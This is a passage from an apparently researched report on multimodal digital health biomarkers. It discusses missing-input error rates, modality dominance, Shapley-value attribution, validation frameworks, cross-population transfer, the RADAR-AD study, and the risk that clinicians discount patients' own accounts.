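An adjustment that ignores which inputs are present can hide how error rates change when some are missing. In *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, Moayedikia (2026) tested a method that gives a set of possible answers meant to include the right one 90 percent of the time. On a task that paired images of digits with recordings of people saying them, the set included the right answer 89 percent of the time when both inputs were present but only 67 percent when one was missing. On two other tasks, it did so in about 95 percent of cases with missing inputs, more often than intended. None of the tasks was medical,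 but the results show why a health score would need a separate error rate for each combination of inputs.

### Modality dominance

A model can receive several signals and still rely almost entirely on one. This is called modality dominance, and it tends to happen when one signal is so predictive during training that the model learns little from the rest. *ShapKO* (Nizam, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from prostate cancer. Its baseline model had an AUROC of 0.831 both with two types of MRI scan and with all three, so the third made no measurable difference.

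Their remedy is to check during training which input contributes most and hide that one more often, so the model has to learn from the others. With all three scans, this raised the AUROC to 0.887. With only the diffusion scan, which shows how water moves through tissue, the AUROC rose from 0.773 to 0.842. The results varied a lot between repetitions, but they suggest that an input's dominance depends partly on how developers train the model, not just on how informative the input is.

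In *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction*, Hooman, Larson and Wu (2026) found a more extreme case in intensive care records. Their model used measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results, doctors' and nurses' notes, and chest X-rays to recognise 25 conditions. For acute cerebrovascular disease, which includes stroke, its F1 score was 0.61 with all inputs and 0.60 without the X-rays, but only 0.12 without the notes. Hooman and colleagues suspect that the model was relying on certain keywords. The notes may also contain the best evidence available, since a chest X-ray shows little about the brain. Either way, calling the stroke prediction multimodal would be misleading, because it depends mostly on the notes.

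In models that combine text with images, the text often dominates. *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026) describes earlier studies in which the image did not affect the answer even when the task seemed to require the image.

When one input dominates a combined score, this matters for privacy as well as accuracy. If the score from the hypothetical phone app depends almost entirely on walking, users who let it record their speech give up private data for little benefit. A developer could check this by switching off each input in turn, and it would be reasonable to require this test before the app requests access to the microphone.

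### Different instruments under the same name

When a score accepts incomplete data, people with different devices are in effect measured with different instruments. In the Alzheimer's experiment, the researchers' own model was right 61.3 percent of the time with all three kinds of data and 51.5 percent of the time with clinical records alone. Both results would appear under the same name, and a patient would have no reason to think that a neighbour's was more reliable.

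Some patients are more likely than others to have missing inputs. Bui and colleagues point out that almost every clinic can record an ECG, while echocardiograms need equipment and expertise found mostly in well-resourced places. The version of their model with an average error of 18.57 points would therefore be used mainly for patients whose clinics have less money. In a phone app, the weaker version would go to people who can't afford a watch, share a phone or have refused a permission, so choosing privacy could mean getting a less accurate score.

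Kaiping Zheng (2026) notes in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* that a laboratory result is often missing because a doctor thought the test unnecessary. A model could learn from such records that a missing test is a sign of good health, and then reassure someone who missed the test because they couldn't get to the clinic.

One response to missing data is to assign more uncertainty to the model's predictions. *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* (2026) proposes adjusting the confidence of each prediction according to how important the missing tests usually are. In *Principled Uncertainty in Clinical AI* (2026), a model's uncertainty was 42.2 percent higher for records without imaging. Uncertainty also differed by 15.3 percent between types of health facility, while accuracy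 differed by only 2.9 percentage points, so an audit of accuracy alone would have missed the difference in uncertainty.

Reporting uncertainty is better than hiding it, but it doesn't give everyone equal service. If doctors act only on scores with low uncertainty, people with the fewest devices will get inconclusive results most often. They will be better protected from false results but will still get less help.

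A single-sensor model also gives people scores of different quality when it has less data from some than from others, such as a day of step counts from one person and a week from another. Combining signals makes these differences larger, and also more numerous because three inputs can be present in seven combinations and six inputs in 63.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

Even a correct score leaves the patient wondering what caused it. A common way to answer is to divide the score among the inputs using Shapley values, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who devised them in 1953 to share a team's winnings among its players. Suppose that *v*(S) is the risk estimate when the model knows only the signals in the set S, and that there are *n* signals in total. The credit for signal *m* is

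credit(*m*) = Σ [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(S and *m*) − *v*(S) ]

where |S| is the number of signals in S and the sum covers every set S that leaves *m* out. Put more simply, you add the signals one at a time in every possible order, note how much the estimate changes when *m* arrives, and take the average. Nizam and colleagues used the same formula, with the model's performance in place of a person's risk, to decide which scan to hide.

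In the invented example of typing and bedtimes, a person whose typing has slowed but whose bedtime is the same has a 30 percent risk, although either fact alone leaves the estimate at 20 percent. If typing comes first it adds nothing, and if it comes second it adds 10 points:

credit for typing = ½ × (20 − 20) + ½ × (30 − 20) = 5 points

Bedtime gets 5 points for the same reason. The two credits add up to the 10-point rise, as Shapley values always do. But neither signal is meaningful by itself. The credits are equal because Shapley values divide each joint effect equally among the signals that take part in it, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains.

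A patient who hears that "half of this is your typing" might reasonably but mistakenly conclude that slow typing is always a bad sign. Someone whose typing has slowed and who also goes to bed later has a risk of 10 percent, and the slow typing is credited with minus 5 points. Someone who goes to bed later but whose typing hasn't changed has a risk of 30 percent, and the unchanged typing is also credited with 5 points.

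If the patient's typing returned to normal, the score would fall by 20 points, to 10 percent, because the combination would have changed. The patient might expect it to fall by only 5. Going to bed later would have the same effect on the score, and there is no reason to think that either change would prevent the illness. So the patient has learned how the method divides 10 points, but not what their typing means or what they should do about it.

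The same credits can also result from different situations, as three invented cases show. In each case, the risk is 20 percent before the model receives either signal.

| How the signals work | Typing alone | Bedtime alone | Both | Credit for each | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative only as a pair | 20% | 20% | 30% | 5 points | +10 |
| Each adds something separate | 25% | 25% | 30% | 5 points | 0 |
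| Each carries the same information | 30% | 30% | 30% | 5 points | −10 |

A patient who wanted to withhold their typing data would need to know which row applied to them, because without typing the estimate would be 20 percent in the first row, 25 percent in the second and still 30 percent in the third. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) confirms the general point that individual Shapley values can't show whether signals work together or duplicate each other.

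The last column shows a partial solution, called an interaction index. For two signals, it is the estimate with both, minus the estimates with each one alone, plus the estimate with neither. In the typing and bedtime example, this gives 30 − 20 − 20 + 20 = 10, so the whole rise comes from the combination of the two signals. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes versions for larger groups of signals.

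*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that a negative interaction index doesn't show whether two signals substitute for each other or one cancels the other. Suppose slow typing raises the estimate from 20 to 30 percent, but the user then reports a broken wrist and the estimate returns to 20. The interaction is −10 points, just as it is for two signals that carry the same information. The number of possible groups of signals also grows quickly as signals are added, and few patients would want to read a list of them.

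### Auditable routes and similar patients

Another approach is to build a model whose parts are easier to inspect. The intensive care model from Hooman and colleagues has ten routes: one for each of the three kinds of data, six for pairs and one for all three together. Order matters within a pair, so interpreting an X-ray using the notes is a separate route from interpreting the notes using an X-ray. For each patient and condition, the model outputs the weight given to each route. It also predicted deaths in intensive care better than the four other fusion methods it was compared with, with an AUROC of 0.80 against 0.77 for the best of them, so the added structure didn't reduce accuracy in this experiment.

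The stroke result shows that the weights alone can mislead readers about which inputs matter. Removing the X-rays hardly changed the predictions, although the model gave 40 percent of the weight to a single route that combined X-rays with notes. Hooman and colleagues discovered the reliance on notes only because they also switched off the inputs, and they recommend combining this test with the weights. A route's weight also doesn't show which words or which part of an image affected the prediction.

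Developers can instead name the joint effect. "Your typing has slowed but your bedtime has not changed" fully describes the invented pattern, and the sleep researchers' 480 named measurements include many relations between signals that a doctor could look up. This works when people already know which relations to measure. A pattern found through early fusion that nobody anticipated may have no short description.

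Kaiping Zheng argues that doctors want to know what happened to similar patients, which lists of influential inputs don't show. He proposes that models return a group of comparable people and their outcomes. For the typing and bedtime score, the explanation would be that 30 of 100 people with the same combination later fell ill. That is more useful than crediting typing and bedtime with 5 points each, and a doctor could check it against the records. But someone still has to decide what counts as similar, and if similarity is based on a learned representation of several signals, that decision may be as hard to explain as the score.

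### Accuracy without an explanation

Some people think medicine should rely less on explanations and more on proven accuracy, so they prefer a well-tested opaque score to an untested one that everyone understands. Doctors prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without knowing how it worked, because trials showed that it did. The heart-rhythm drugs in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial had a convincing explanation, but patients who took them were more likely to die than patients who took a placebo.

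The argument applies equally to single-sensor biomarkers. Bui and colleagues cite a neural network that uses only an ECG to detect an ejection fraction of 35 percent or less, a sign of a weak heart, with an AUROC of 0.93. Nobody can trace how it gets from the raw signal to the result. In one respect a combined model is easier to investigate, because a researcher can remove the walking or speech data and see what changes, whereas a slice of an ECG doesn't correspond to anything as easy to name.

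Proven accuracy is a good reason to trust a score that no one can explain, provided that the accuracy was proven for the version the patient receives. A trial of the complete phone app would provide little evidence of its accuracy for someone who has switched off the microphone. Developers could test the common combinations of inputs, publish an error rate for each and withhold scores for the rest. That would prevent many unnoticed errors, but anyone with an untested combination would get no score.

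## Validation studies: what a score can support

Developers need something to check the score against before they can publish an error rate. For heart rate, they can use a chest electrocardiogram. For the risk of cognitive decline, they have to choose among a doctor's diagnosis, a memory test, a questionnaire and a brain scan, and that choice limits what they can conclude from the result.

### Verification, analytical validation and clinical validation

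Researchers who check digital measures often follow the V3 framework, set out in 2020 in *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)*. Its three steps start with the sensor and end with the patient. A 2024 extension, V3+, added a test of whether people can use the device. According to *A Hierarchical Framework for Selecting Reference Measures for the Analytical Validation*, V3+ has become the international standard, and dozens of organisations have adopted it.

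The table applies the steps to walking speed and to the hypothetical phone app's score of 0.37 for cognitive decline.

| Step | Question | Walking speed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the sensor record the raw signal correctly? | Test the accelerometer on a known movement | Test each sensor separately |
| Usability validation (added in V3+) | Can the intended users work it? | Watch people fit the ankle sensor | Watch people keep three data streams running |
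| Analytical validation | Does the software measure the intended quantity accurately? | Compare with a stopwatch | No quantity to compare with |
| Clinical validation | Does the result relate to a patient's condition? | Compare people with and without the disease | Compare scores with diagnoses |

Developers can still do analytical validation on the inputs to the combined score, for example by timing the walking and counting the pauses in speech by hand. But no instrument could show that the 0.37 should have been 0.35, so after checking the inputs, developers have to go straight to comparing the final score with diagnoses. If the score does badly, it is hard to tell whether the software measures poorly or whether what it measures is a poor sign of dementia, whereas a researcher can test these separately for walking speed. "ECG age", which uses a single sensor, has the same problem as the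 combined score, because the problem comes from inference, not from combining signals.

Published studies cover verification and analytical validation less often than clinical validation. *Digital Health Technologies for Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias*, a 2024 review, found that 69 percent of the evidence covered clinical validation, 34 percent covered analytical validation, and only three papers reported verification. Manufacturers may have verified their sensors without publishing the results, but nobody outside the company can check unpublished results.

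The phrase "clinically validated" is also ambiguous. In V3 it means that a measure is meaningfully related to a patient's condition. *Quality of Evidence in Remote Monitoring of Patients With Liver Cirrhosis*, a 2026 review, describes clinical validation as showing that using the technology benefits patients. A score could easily be related to a patient's condition even if using it doesn't benefit patients.

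When no direct check exists, researchers can compare a digital measure with questionnaires about something similar. Turner, Floden and colleagues (2025), in *Methods for Analytical Validation of Novel Digital Clinical Measures*, tried this with four existing datasets. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The strongest simple correlation was −0.33, between how often people tapped a phone screen in a set exercise and their ratings on a Parkinson's scale. Daily steps had a correlation of −0.16 with a depression questionnaire. The number of times people woke at night had almost no relationship with their answers about anxiety, depression or self-esteem.

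Turner and colleagues give three possible reasons for a weak correlation: the study design may be poor, the questionnaire may capture only part of what the sensor measures, or there may be no relationship. The correlation alone can't show which is true. When they used a method that allows for measurement error, the estimated correlation between depression and the number of different people someone phoned rose from 0.18 to 0.34. But the study had only 89 people, and the statistical model fitted their data poorly on some tests.

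One recommendation for validation studies is to choose a questionnaire that covers the same period as the sensor data and measures the same thing. The second condition is hard to meet for a score based on walking, speech and typing, because few questionnaires cover that combination.

### Inferential validity

A measure can pass all these steps and still support a particular decision poorly. In *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures*, Tekwe, Oladuti and colleagues (2026) propose a further check on the conclusion itself. They define inferential validity as the extent to which a measure supports a trustworthy conclusion, given the whole system that produced it, including the device, its software, how people wear it and any missing data. They ask whether the measure fits the question, whether measurement errors could change the answer, and whether the answer would hold with other devices,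 software versions or groups of people.

The clearest example involves continuous glucose monitors, which people with diabetes wear to track their sugar levels. Doctors worry when someone spends more than 4 percent of the time, about an hour a day, below 70 milligrams per decilitre. In one dataset, 45 people wore two brands of sensor at once. Seventeen of them were over the 4 percent limit according to the Abbott FreeStyle Libre Pro, but none were according to the Dexcom G6 Pro. For some people, the two estimates of time spent below 70 differed by more than 80 percentage points.

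A small disagreement can have this effect when someone's glucose stays close to the limit. Suppose it is 72 all night, and one sensor reads 3 too high and the other 3 too low. The first sensor reads 75 and records no time below the limit, while the second reads 69 and records the whole night below it. The comparison doesn't show which brand was more accurate. A doctor might reduce the insulin dose for 17 people or for nobody, depending on which sensor they wore.

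The other example is the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Tekwe and colleagues looked for cases where the device read 90 percent or more but an arterial blood sample showed less than 90. This happened in 6.6 percent of observations in people with light skin, 6.2 percent in those with medium skin and 18.9 percent in those with dark skin. On average, the devices agreed acceptably with the blood samples, so a validation study that reported only the average would not have shown this difference.

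Both failures involve a single sensor, so unequal errors and misleading thresholds can occur without combining signals. Researchers could find the oximeter's bias because a blood sample measures oxygen reliably regardless of skin colour. A dementia score lacks such a check if developers compare it only with doctors' diagnoses, because it could miss the same patients as the doctors and still look accurate. This risk applies to any inferred score, however many signals it uses.

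Tekwe and colleagues also include a table of six common ways for a conclusion to fail. Five of them, including disagreement between sensors, software updates and use in a new population, apply to any digital measure. The sixth is specific to combined measures and mainly concerns missing inputs. If a clinic doesn't supply an input, the result may depend partly on how the clinic works and not only on the patient's health. They recommend testing the score without some inputs, documenting how the model combines them, and checking that the model stays calibrated across sites.

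Combining signals also makes some of the other five problems more frequent. Walking speed from one ankle sensor depends on one manufacturer's software, while a combined score may depend on a phone, a watch and a keyboard app from three companies. An update to any of them could change the score. Tekwe and colleagues advise repeating validation after any material change. If each of the three products had two such changes a year, the developer would have to repeat validation six times a year.

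Adding signals does not remove an error that they share. If every sensor reads too high for the same person, the average will also be too high. Tekwe and colleagues make a similar point about studies of physical activity and body fat, where smoothing a person's activity data makes the daily curve tidier but does not remove systematic error. In simulations, methods that corrected the measurement error estimated the relationship much more accurately, reducing one measure of error by 80 to 90 percent.

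The proposal includes a sensible rule that the amount of evidence required should match the consequences. A chart of someone's daily steps may need only a clear description of how the software made it, while an alert that could lead to a brain scan needs much more. The proposal sets no pass mark, however, and none of its worked examples is a combined score.

### Scores trained on questionnaires

People forget how they felt last week, and some don't want to admit that they are depressed, which is one reason to want a measure that doesn't rely on their answers. *Digital biomarkers for non-motor symptoms in Parkinson's disease* (Janssen Daalen, van den Bergh and colleagues, 2024) describes digital biomarkers as a more objective alternative to occasional clinic assessments. But developers who train a score on people's answers can't use those answers to show that the score is better.

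Suppose 20 of 100 people are depressed. A questionnaire identifies 16 of them but misses four who play down their symptoms, while a phone score correctly identifies all 20. A researcher who checks the phone score against the questionnaire will count the extra four as false alarms, and a worse score that missed the same four people would appear perfect.

A model can, in principle, be more accurate than the answers it learned from. Random mistakes in people's answers tend to cancel out over thousands of questionnaires, but a consistent bias doesn't. If men tend to under-report low mood, the model will learn that men who behave in a certain way are well, even when their mood is low. Proving that a model outperforms the questionnaire would also take other evidence, such as a careful clinical interview or a record of who later needed treatment. Turner and colleagues make the general point that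 even perfect agreement with a poor reference may not be enough to validate a measure meant to improve on it.

Health labels in these datasets often come from participants' own answers. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) describes a much-used collection of student phone and wristband data in which researchers took the "ground truth" about depression from a short weekly questionnaire and a longer one at the end of term. Schuetz and colleagues call the medical labels in their dataset a proxy for people's health, because participants reported their own conditions and the survey didn't record when a doctor had diagnosed them.

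Pain is something a person feels, so there may be no better standard for measuring it than the person's own report. Janssen Daalen and colleagues describe a study in which 68 people with HIV wore a movement sensor on the hip for a week. The sensor-based classification of chronic pain matched the person's own report 75 percent of the time. The study gives no reason to trust the sensor-based result over the person's report in the other quarter of cases, and such a disagreement is normally evidence that the sensor-based result is wrong.

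A combined measure might still help people who can't describe their pain. The same review covers an app for people with dementia that uses facial expressions, voice and movement. In 40 people, its results correlated strongly (0.88) with a pain scale that caregivers filled in, but only when the app also included questionnaires. However, the app learns to match a caregiver's judgement, which may itself be wrong.

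A model that predicts questionnaire scores has the same limitation whether it uses one signal or five. Some developers make the conventional test one of the inputs. Park and Jeong (2026), in *Research on Threshold Optimization and Variability-Based Digital Biomarker Approaches*, combined a standard memory and thinking test with sleep and activity data from 174 adults to recognise cognitive impairment, with an AUROC of 0.676. They chose the alert threshold from the same dataset and then tested it on 33 people. Their percentages correspond to finding 4 of the 7 people with impairment, although the main aim was to avoid missing such people. Doctors often use tests of this kind to diagnose impairment, and if they did so here, the model would be partly predicting the test from itself.

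### Transfer to new people

A score may match its reference standard well in one group and badly in another. *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well* (Müller et al., 2021) reports that predictions of depression from location alone were much worse in a large, mixed sample than in a smaller group of students.

Using several signals didn't prevent poor performance across datasets. *GLOBEM Dataset* (2022) combines phone and Fitbit data from 497 University of Washington students, collected in four yearly rounds from 2018 to 2021. Researchers tested 18 depression-detection algorithms on four datasets of this kind, and *PULSE* (2026) describes many of the cross-dataset results as near chance.

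Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*, offered the explanation that the behaviours that predict depression differ between groups. Staying at home all day, for example, might be a warning sign in a student who normally goes to lectures but mean nothing in someone who works from home. A model trained mostly on students could then wrongly flag the home worker, and collecting more data from students wouldn't correct the error.

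Later work hasn't solved this. For *EmoPhone*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) collected phone and Fitbit data from 282 students at one Korean university in three yearly rounds. The students also rated their stress, mood, alertness and feelings of disturbance about seven times a day. The researchers trained models to tell high ratings from low ones and made the test harder in stages.

| Whom the model had to predict | Average AUROC | AUROC for stress |
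|---|---|---|
| The same students, on later days | 0.598 | 0.627 |
| Other students in the same year | 0.568 | 0.554 |
| Students in a different year | 0.542 | 0.525 |

None of these figures is far above chance, and they are somewhat inflated because each comes from the best of many models for that rating. The groups were about as similar as one could hope for, with the same university, nearly the same average age and the same brand of wristband, yet the models lost most of their ability to predict stress. The later rounds differed in several ways, including the study procedures, so the decline doesn't show that behaviour changed. Techniques for helping models transfer between groups added at most 0.007 to the basic neural network's AUROC.

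Another 2026 study, *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data*, also reports low performance for models that have to work across different people. Accuracy varied with demographic characteristics and with how depressed people were. Such a score could be least reliable for the patients who most need it, and this wouldn't be visible in an average result, just as the oximeter's errors weren't.

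One response is to train a separate model for each person. In Zhang and colleagues' study, having earlier data from the same students helped, but the average was still below 0.6. A personal model also still depends on self-report, because the person must first answer questions for days or weeks. *TimeSRL* (2026) instead has a language model describe the sensor data in words and then make its prediction from the description alone, in the hope that a description of someone's habits will transfer better than raw numbers. *OAK-Mind* (November 2026) still listed transfer as an open problem for the field.

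Some evidence supports combining signals. A 2026 review, *Distinguishing Common Digital Phenotyping and Self-Report Parameters for Monitoring and Predicting Depression*, found the strongest predictions in studies that used several sources of data, especially with machine learning or models fitted to each person. But a model with more inputs also has more chances to learn local details, such as one university's timetable, and these would raise its score in a test on the same group of people. Researchers have to test the model on people from somewhere else to tell this effect from real improvement.

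Digital biomarker studies rarely test their scores on people outside the original sample. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a 2026 review, reports that only 2 percent of phone and wearable studies had external validation and that the typical sample was about 60 people. For dementia, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues cite a review of 431 digital biomarker studies in which the average AUROC for recognising Alzheimer's disease with AI was 0.887. Fewer than 3 percent of those studies had tested their results prospectively on an outside group, and only 24 had examined multimodal biomarkers. The average AUROC is therefore weak evidence of how well a combined score would perform in a new clinic.

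### RADAR-AD

RADAR-AD, the European study of 237 people from which Brem and colleagues drew their ethical lessons, was a serious attempt to fill this gap. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, it aimed to detect subtle problems in early Alzheimer's disease by "integrating a meaningful combination" of phone, wearable and home-sensor measures.

In January 2025, Lentzen, Vairavan and colleagues published the main results of *RADAR-AD*, based on 229 participants from 13 European sites. Of these, 69 were healthy, 39 had preclinical disease (abnormal amyloid but normal thinking), 65 had prodromal disease (mild impairment) and 56 had mild-to-moderate dementia. The researchers tested six technologies: a Fitbit, a wrist accelerometer, gait sensors, a speech task, a simulated cash withdrawal and Altoida, a phone or tablet app with augmented-reality tasks.

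The study compared the technologies with two conventional measures. One was the Amsterdam iADL, a questionnaire about everyday activities that a partner or other caregiver filled in. The other was a set of composite scores from clinical tests and questionnaires. The table shows AUROCs for distinguishing healthy people from each of the other groups.

| Healthy people compared with | Best single technology | Caregiver questionnaire | Composite clinical scores |
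|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical disease | 0.671 (wrist accelerometer) | 0.672 | 0.654 |
| Prodromal disease | 0.730 (Altoida) | 0.816 | 0.879 |
| Mild-to-moderate dementia | 0.769 (speech task) | about 0.96 | about 0.96 |

For people with mild impairment, a questionnaire did better than any of the devices. The best device result came from a test at the first clinic visit. The best home device for this group was the Fitbit, at 0.693 after up to eight weeks of wear. Collecting weeks of someone's sleep and movement data for this purpose would be hard to justify if their partner could give a better answer on a short form.

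The comparison favours the conventional measures, though, because the researchers sorted people into stages using a brief cognitive test and a clinical rating of dementia, which cover much the same abilities as the questionnaire and the clinical scores. The preclinical group provides a more independent test, because it differed from the healthy group mainly in amyloid. In that group, the accelerometer did as well as the questionnaire, but neither did well. Everyone in the study also had to have a partner, relative or friend who would take part. Many people who live alone have nobody to fill in the questionnaire, and even a weaker digital measure might be useful for them.

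A "single technology" here can use more than one sensor. Altoida's score draws on hand movements, touch and walking, and a Fitbit records both movement and pulse, so both are multimodal by this report's definition. The wrist accelerometer and the speech task each used one modality, and each gave the best device result for one of the three groups, so the results don't consistently favour either kind of biomarker. Twelve people with dementia tried Altoida, but they had trouble even with drawing a circle on the screen, and the researchers stopped using it with that group.

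In their 2025 analysis, Lentzen and colleagues added each technology to the composite clinical scores and found little or no benefit in most comparisons. They didn't combine the technologies with one another, leaving that for future studies.

The study's only reported result for a combined digital measure comes from an earlier conference abstract, *A multimodal digital biomarker of functional deficits in early‐stage Alzheimer's disease* (Vairavan, Lentzen and colleagues, 2023). The abstract covered the first 175 participants and combined gait, speech, the banking task and Altoida. The average AUROC was above 0.60 in every comparison between groups, and above 0.65 in comparisons of healthy people with each stage of disease. Adding conventional cognitive tests improved the results considerably, except for preclinical disease.

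Vairavan and colleagues concluded that the combined signal was much stronger than individual tests in prodromal and mild disease, but the abstract doesn't give the individual results for comparison. It gives only averages, as above 0.60 and 0.65. Altoida alone later reached 0.730 for prodromal disease, in a somewhat different set of participants. The combination may have done better than that, but the published figures don't show it.

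## Studies of self-reports and interviews with patients, clinicians and developers

A smartwatch sometimes shows a high stress score when its wearer feels calm. A validation study that used questionnaires as its reference standard can't determine whether the score or the wearer's report is correct, but researchers can still find out how often the two differ, what those cases have in common, and what doctors and patients think should happen next.

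### Stress, tiredness and sleep on a smartwatch

For *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (2025), Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues had students in the Netherlands wear a Garmin watch for 85 days and answer four short surveys a day on their phones. One item, rated from 1 to 7, was "I feel stressed right now". The watch also gave a stress score from 0 to 100 every three minutes. It calculates the score from heart rate, the variation in time between heartbeats, and activity, so the score is a multimodal biomarker. The company behind the algorithm hasn't published enough detail for anyone to reproduce it.

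Among 730 students, a one-point rise in a student's own stress rating went with an average rise of 0.49 points in the watch's stress score. So the score of a student who went from "not at all" stressed to "very much" would rise by about three points out of 100, while the bands that Garmin labels low, medium and high stress are each about 25 points wide. The relationship varied a lot between students, and the estimated spread, taken at face value, implies that for about a third of them the score tended to fall when they felt more stressed. The researchers averaged the watch data over periods from 15 minutes to four hours, before, around and after each survey, but the average rise never exceeded 0.67 points.

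The watch tracked tiredness somewhat better. Garmin's "body battery" score, which is meant to show how much energy the wearer has left, fell by 1.55 points for each one-point rise in tiredness. The hours of sleep the watch recorded were clearly related to how well students said they had slept.

One explanation is that "stress" can mean either bodily arousal or the feeling of being stressed. A pulse sensor can detect arousal, but climbing the stairs, drinking coffee and looking forward to a party can all cause it. The score could therefore be a decent measure of arousal but a poor measure of whether someone feels stressed. Siepe and colleagues also acknowledge possible measurement problems in both the watch data and the survey answers. One of the researchers told Leiden University (2025) that "there's no such thing as objective data", because sensors have errors and gaps too. In this study,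 the typical student was missing 42 percent of the watch's stress data and 33 percent of the survey answers, partly because the watch doesn't score stress during exercise.

In *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025), heart rate alone was more strongly related to students' self-reported stress than Garmin's combined score was, so combining signals doesn't seem to have helped. Most of the students were not very stressed, and the study excluded anyone with moderate or severe depression, so self-reported stress and Garmin's score might agree better in patients.

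### How a recorded night felt

Sleep doctors have long known about this kind of disagreement. Some people with insomnia say they hardly slept, although the recording shows hours of sleep. Thapa and colleagues cite research that attributes the mismatch partly to heightened arousal during sleep and to changes in how the sleeping brain filters sensations. The standard sleep laboratory report reduces the recording to sleep stages, event counts and a few totals, so the patient may have noticed something that the report leaves out.

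Thapa and colleagues used recordings from BioSerenity, a company whose patients had filled in questionnaires. They trained SleepFM-2, a sleep model that also predicted later diagnoses, to predict the patients' answers. They compared it with a model that used 141 pieces of information, including the patient's age and sex, the standard report, and more detailed measurements of brain waves and eye movements.

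On six questions about the recorded night, such as whether the patient had trouble falling asleep, SleepFM-2 had an average AUROC of 0.750, against 0.725 for the rival. On a composite of answers about how people usually sleep, SleepFM-2 had no real advantage (0.680 against 0.677), which makes sense because one night in a laboratory provides little information about a habit.

In about 36 percent of cases, the patient's estimate of total sleep differed from the recorded figure by more than 90 minutes. SleepFM-2 could also predict these cases to a modest extent, with an AUROC of 0.646, compared with about 0.622 for the rival model.

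These results suggest that more data need not obscure what people feel. A patient who says they lay awake half the night, but whose standard report shows seven hours of sleep, could get some support from a fuller analysis of the same recording. That support is weak, however, and it comes from keeping more of the recording's detail rather than from adding signals, since SleepFM-2 and its rival both drew on the same multi-channel recordings. The model also had to be trained on patients' answers, and Thapa and colleagues advise against using it to replace those answers.

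A score that predicts disagreement between a patient's account of their sleep and the recording could be used against the patient. A high score might lead one doctor to look at the recording again and another to discount what the patient is about to say. The second doctor would be misusing the score, because the model predicts only the size of the mismatch and can't distinguish a patient who underestimates their sleep from one who overestimates it.

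### Psychiatric patients who contradict the data

In *First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, Slack and Barclay (2023) argue that digital phenotyping could make it easier to dismiss what psychiatric patients say. Digital phenotyping is the continuous analysis of data from phones and wearables to infer whether someone is ill. Slack and Barclay draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a knower. They are most concerned with testimonial injustice, in which a listener believes someone less than they should because of a prejudice against people like them.

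They argue that apps will sometimes make wrong inferences and that psychiatric patients are in a bad position to correct them. For example, an app might infer depression because someone has stopped charging their phone, when the phone is just switched off. Asking the person is ordinarily the quickest way to find out, but doctors may treat a psychiatric patient's denial as a symptom. Psychiatry also has few blood tests or scans to settle a diagnosis, so doctors may be too impressed by data that look objective. They would then be unlikely to believe the patient, who knows most about the error, and the patient could be given the wrong treatment or even detained.

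Such a patient might often be right. Slack and Barclay describe a study that used location, calls, sleep, surveys and other smartphone data to predict relapse in 63 people with schizophrenia, with a sensitivity of 89 percent and a specificity of 75 percent. Suppose that 20 of 200 patients are about to relapse. At those rates, the system would flag about 18 of the 20, along with 45 of the other 180. If all 63 flagged patients insisted that they were fine, 45 would be right, and a psychiatrist who attributed every denial to lack of insight would be wrong about seven times in ten.

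Slack and Barclay cite studies in which patients said that staff had ignored their complaints about side effects. They also cite research on automated systems that track prescriptions, in which clinicians gave more weight to the systems' information than to the patient's own account. Neither set of studies involved sensors. If clinicians already defer to prescription records, they were discounting patients' accounts long before scores combined data from several sensors.

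In *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*, Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen (2025) list nine core claims from research on the subject, including that epistemic injustice is common in medicine and that people with mental disorders are especially vulnerable to it. They found no empirical support for any of them. The literature relies on individual cases, and later papers often cite earlier ones as if those had proved these claims. As of March 2025, nobody had developed a way to measure epistemic injustice in healthcare.

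They also doubt that the cases show what people take them to show. In one, a doctor is stitching a woman after childbirth. When she says it really hurts, he replies that he is nearly finished. Carel and Kidd, who introduced the case, thought he had failed to take her pain seriously. Nielsen and colleagues point out that if he had one stitch left, an anaesthetic would have meant at least two more pinpricks, so he may have explained himself badly without disbelieving her. Slack and Barclay mention a young man in Munich whose psychiatrist mistook his true claim to be related to the Soviet leader for a delusion. That could also have been an honest mistake. On Fricker's definition, disbelieving a patient is testimonial injustice only if prejudice caused the disbelief, and a short anecdote can't establish that. Nielsen and colleagues add that psychosis or dementia can reduce some patients' ability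 to give a reliable account.

This is a good objection to claims about how common the injustice is, but it matters less for deciding how to use a score. A wrongly detained patient is no better off if the doctor was unprejudiced but trusted the software too much. Researchers could also study the problem without agreeing on a definition. They could give psychiatrists the same case with and without a score, see how much their judgement changes, and check whether it changes more when the patient has a history of mental illness.

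Slack and Barclay's main recommendations would be sensible even if epistemic injustice were rare. They say a result should at most start a conversation with the patient, and should never be enough on its own to justify involuntary treatment. They also want people with experience of mental illness to help design these tools. A review they cite found that only 4 of 132 studies had involved such people substantially. They accept that the data could sometimes help patients, for instance by supporting someone who says a drug isn't working.

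### Several signals in agreement

A patient would probably find it harder to contradict three signals than one. This is partly as it should be, because researchers combine signals to make the inference stronger. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20 percent chance of being depressed. The patient's phone shows fewer steps, fewer places visited and fewer calls, and each of these changes is twice as common in people with depression as in people without it. One change raises the probability to 33 percent, and all three raise it to 67 percent if they are independent.

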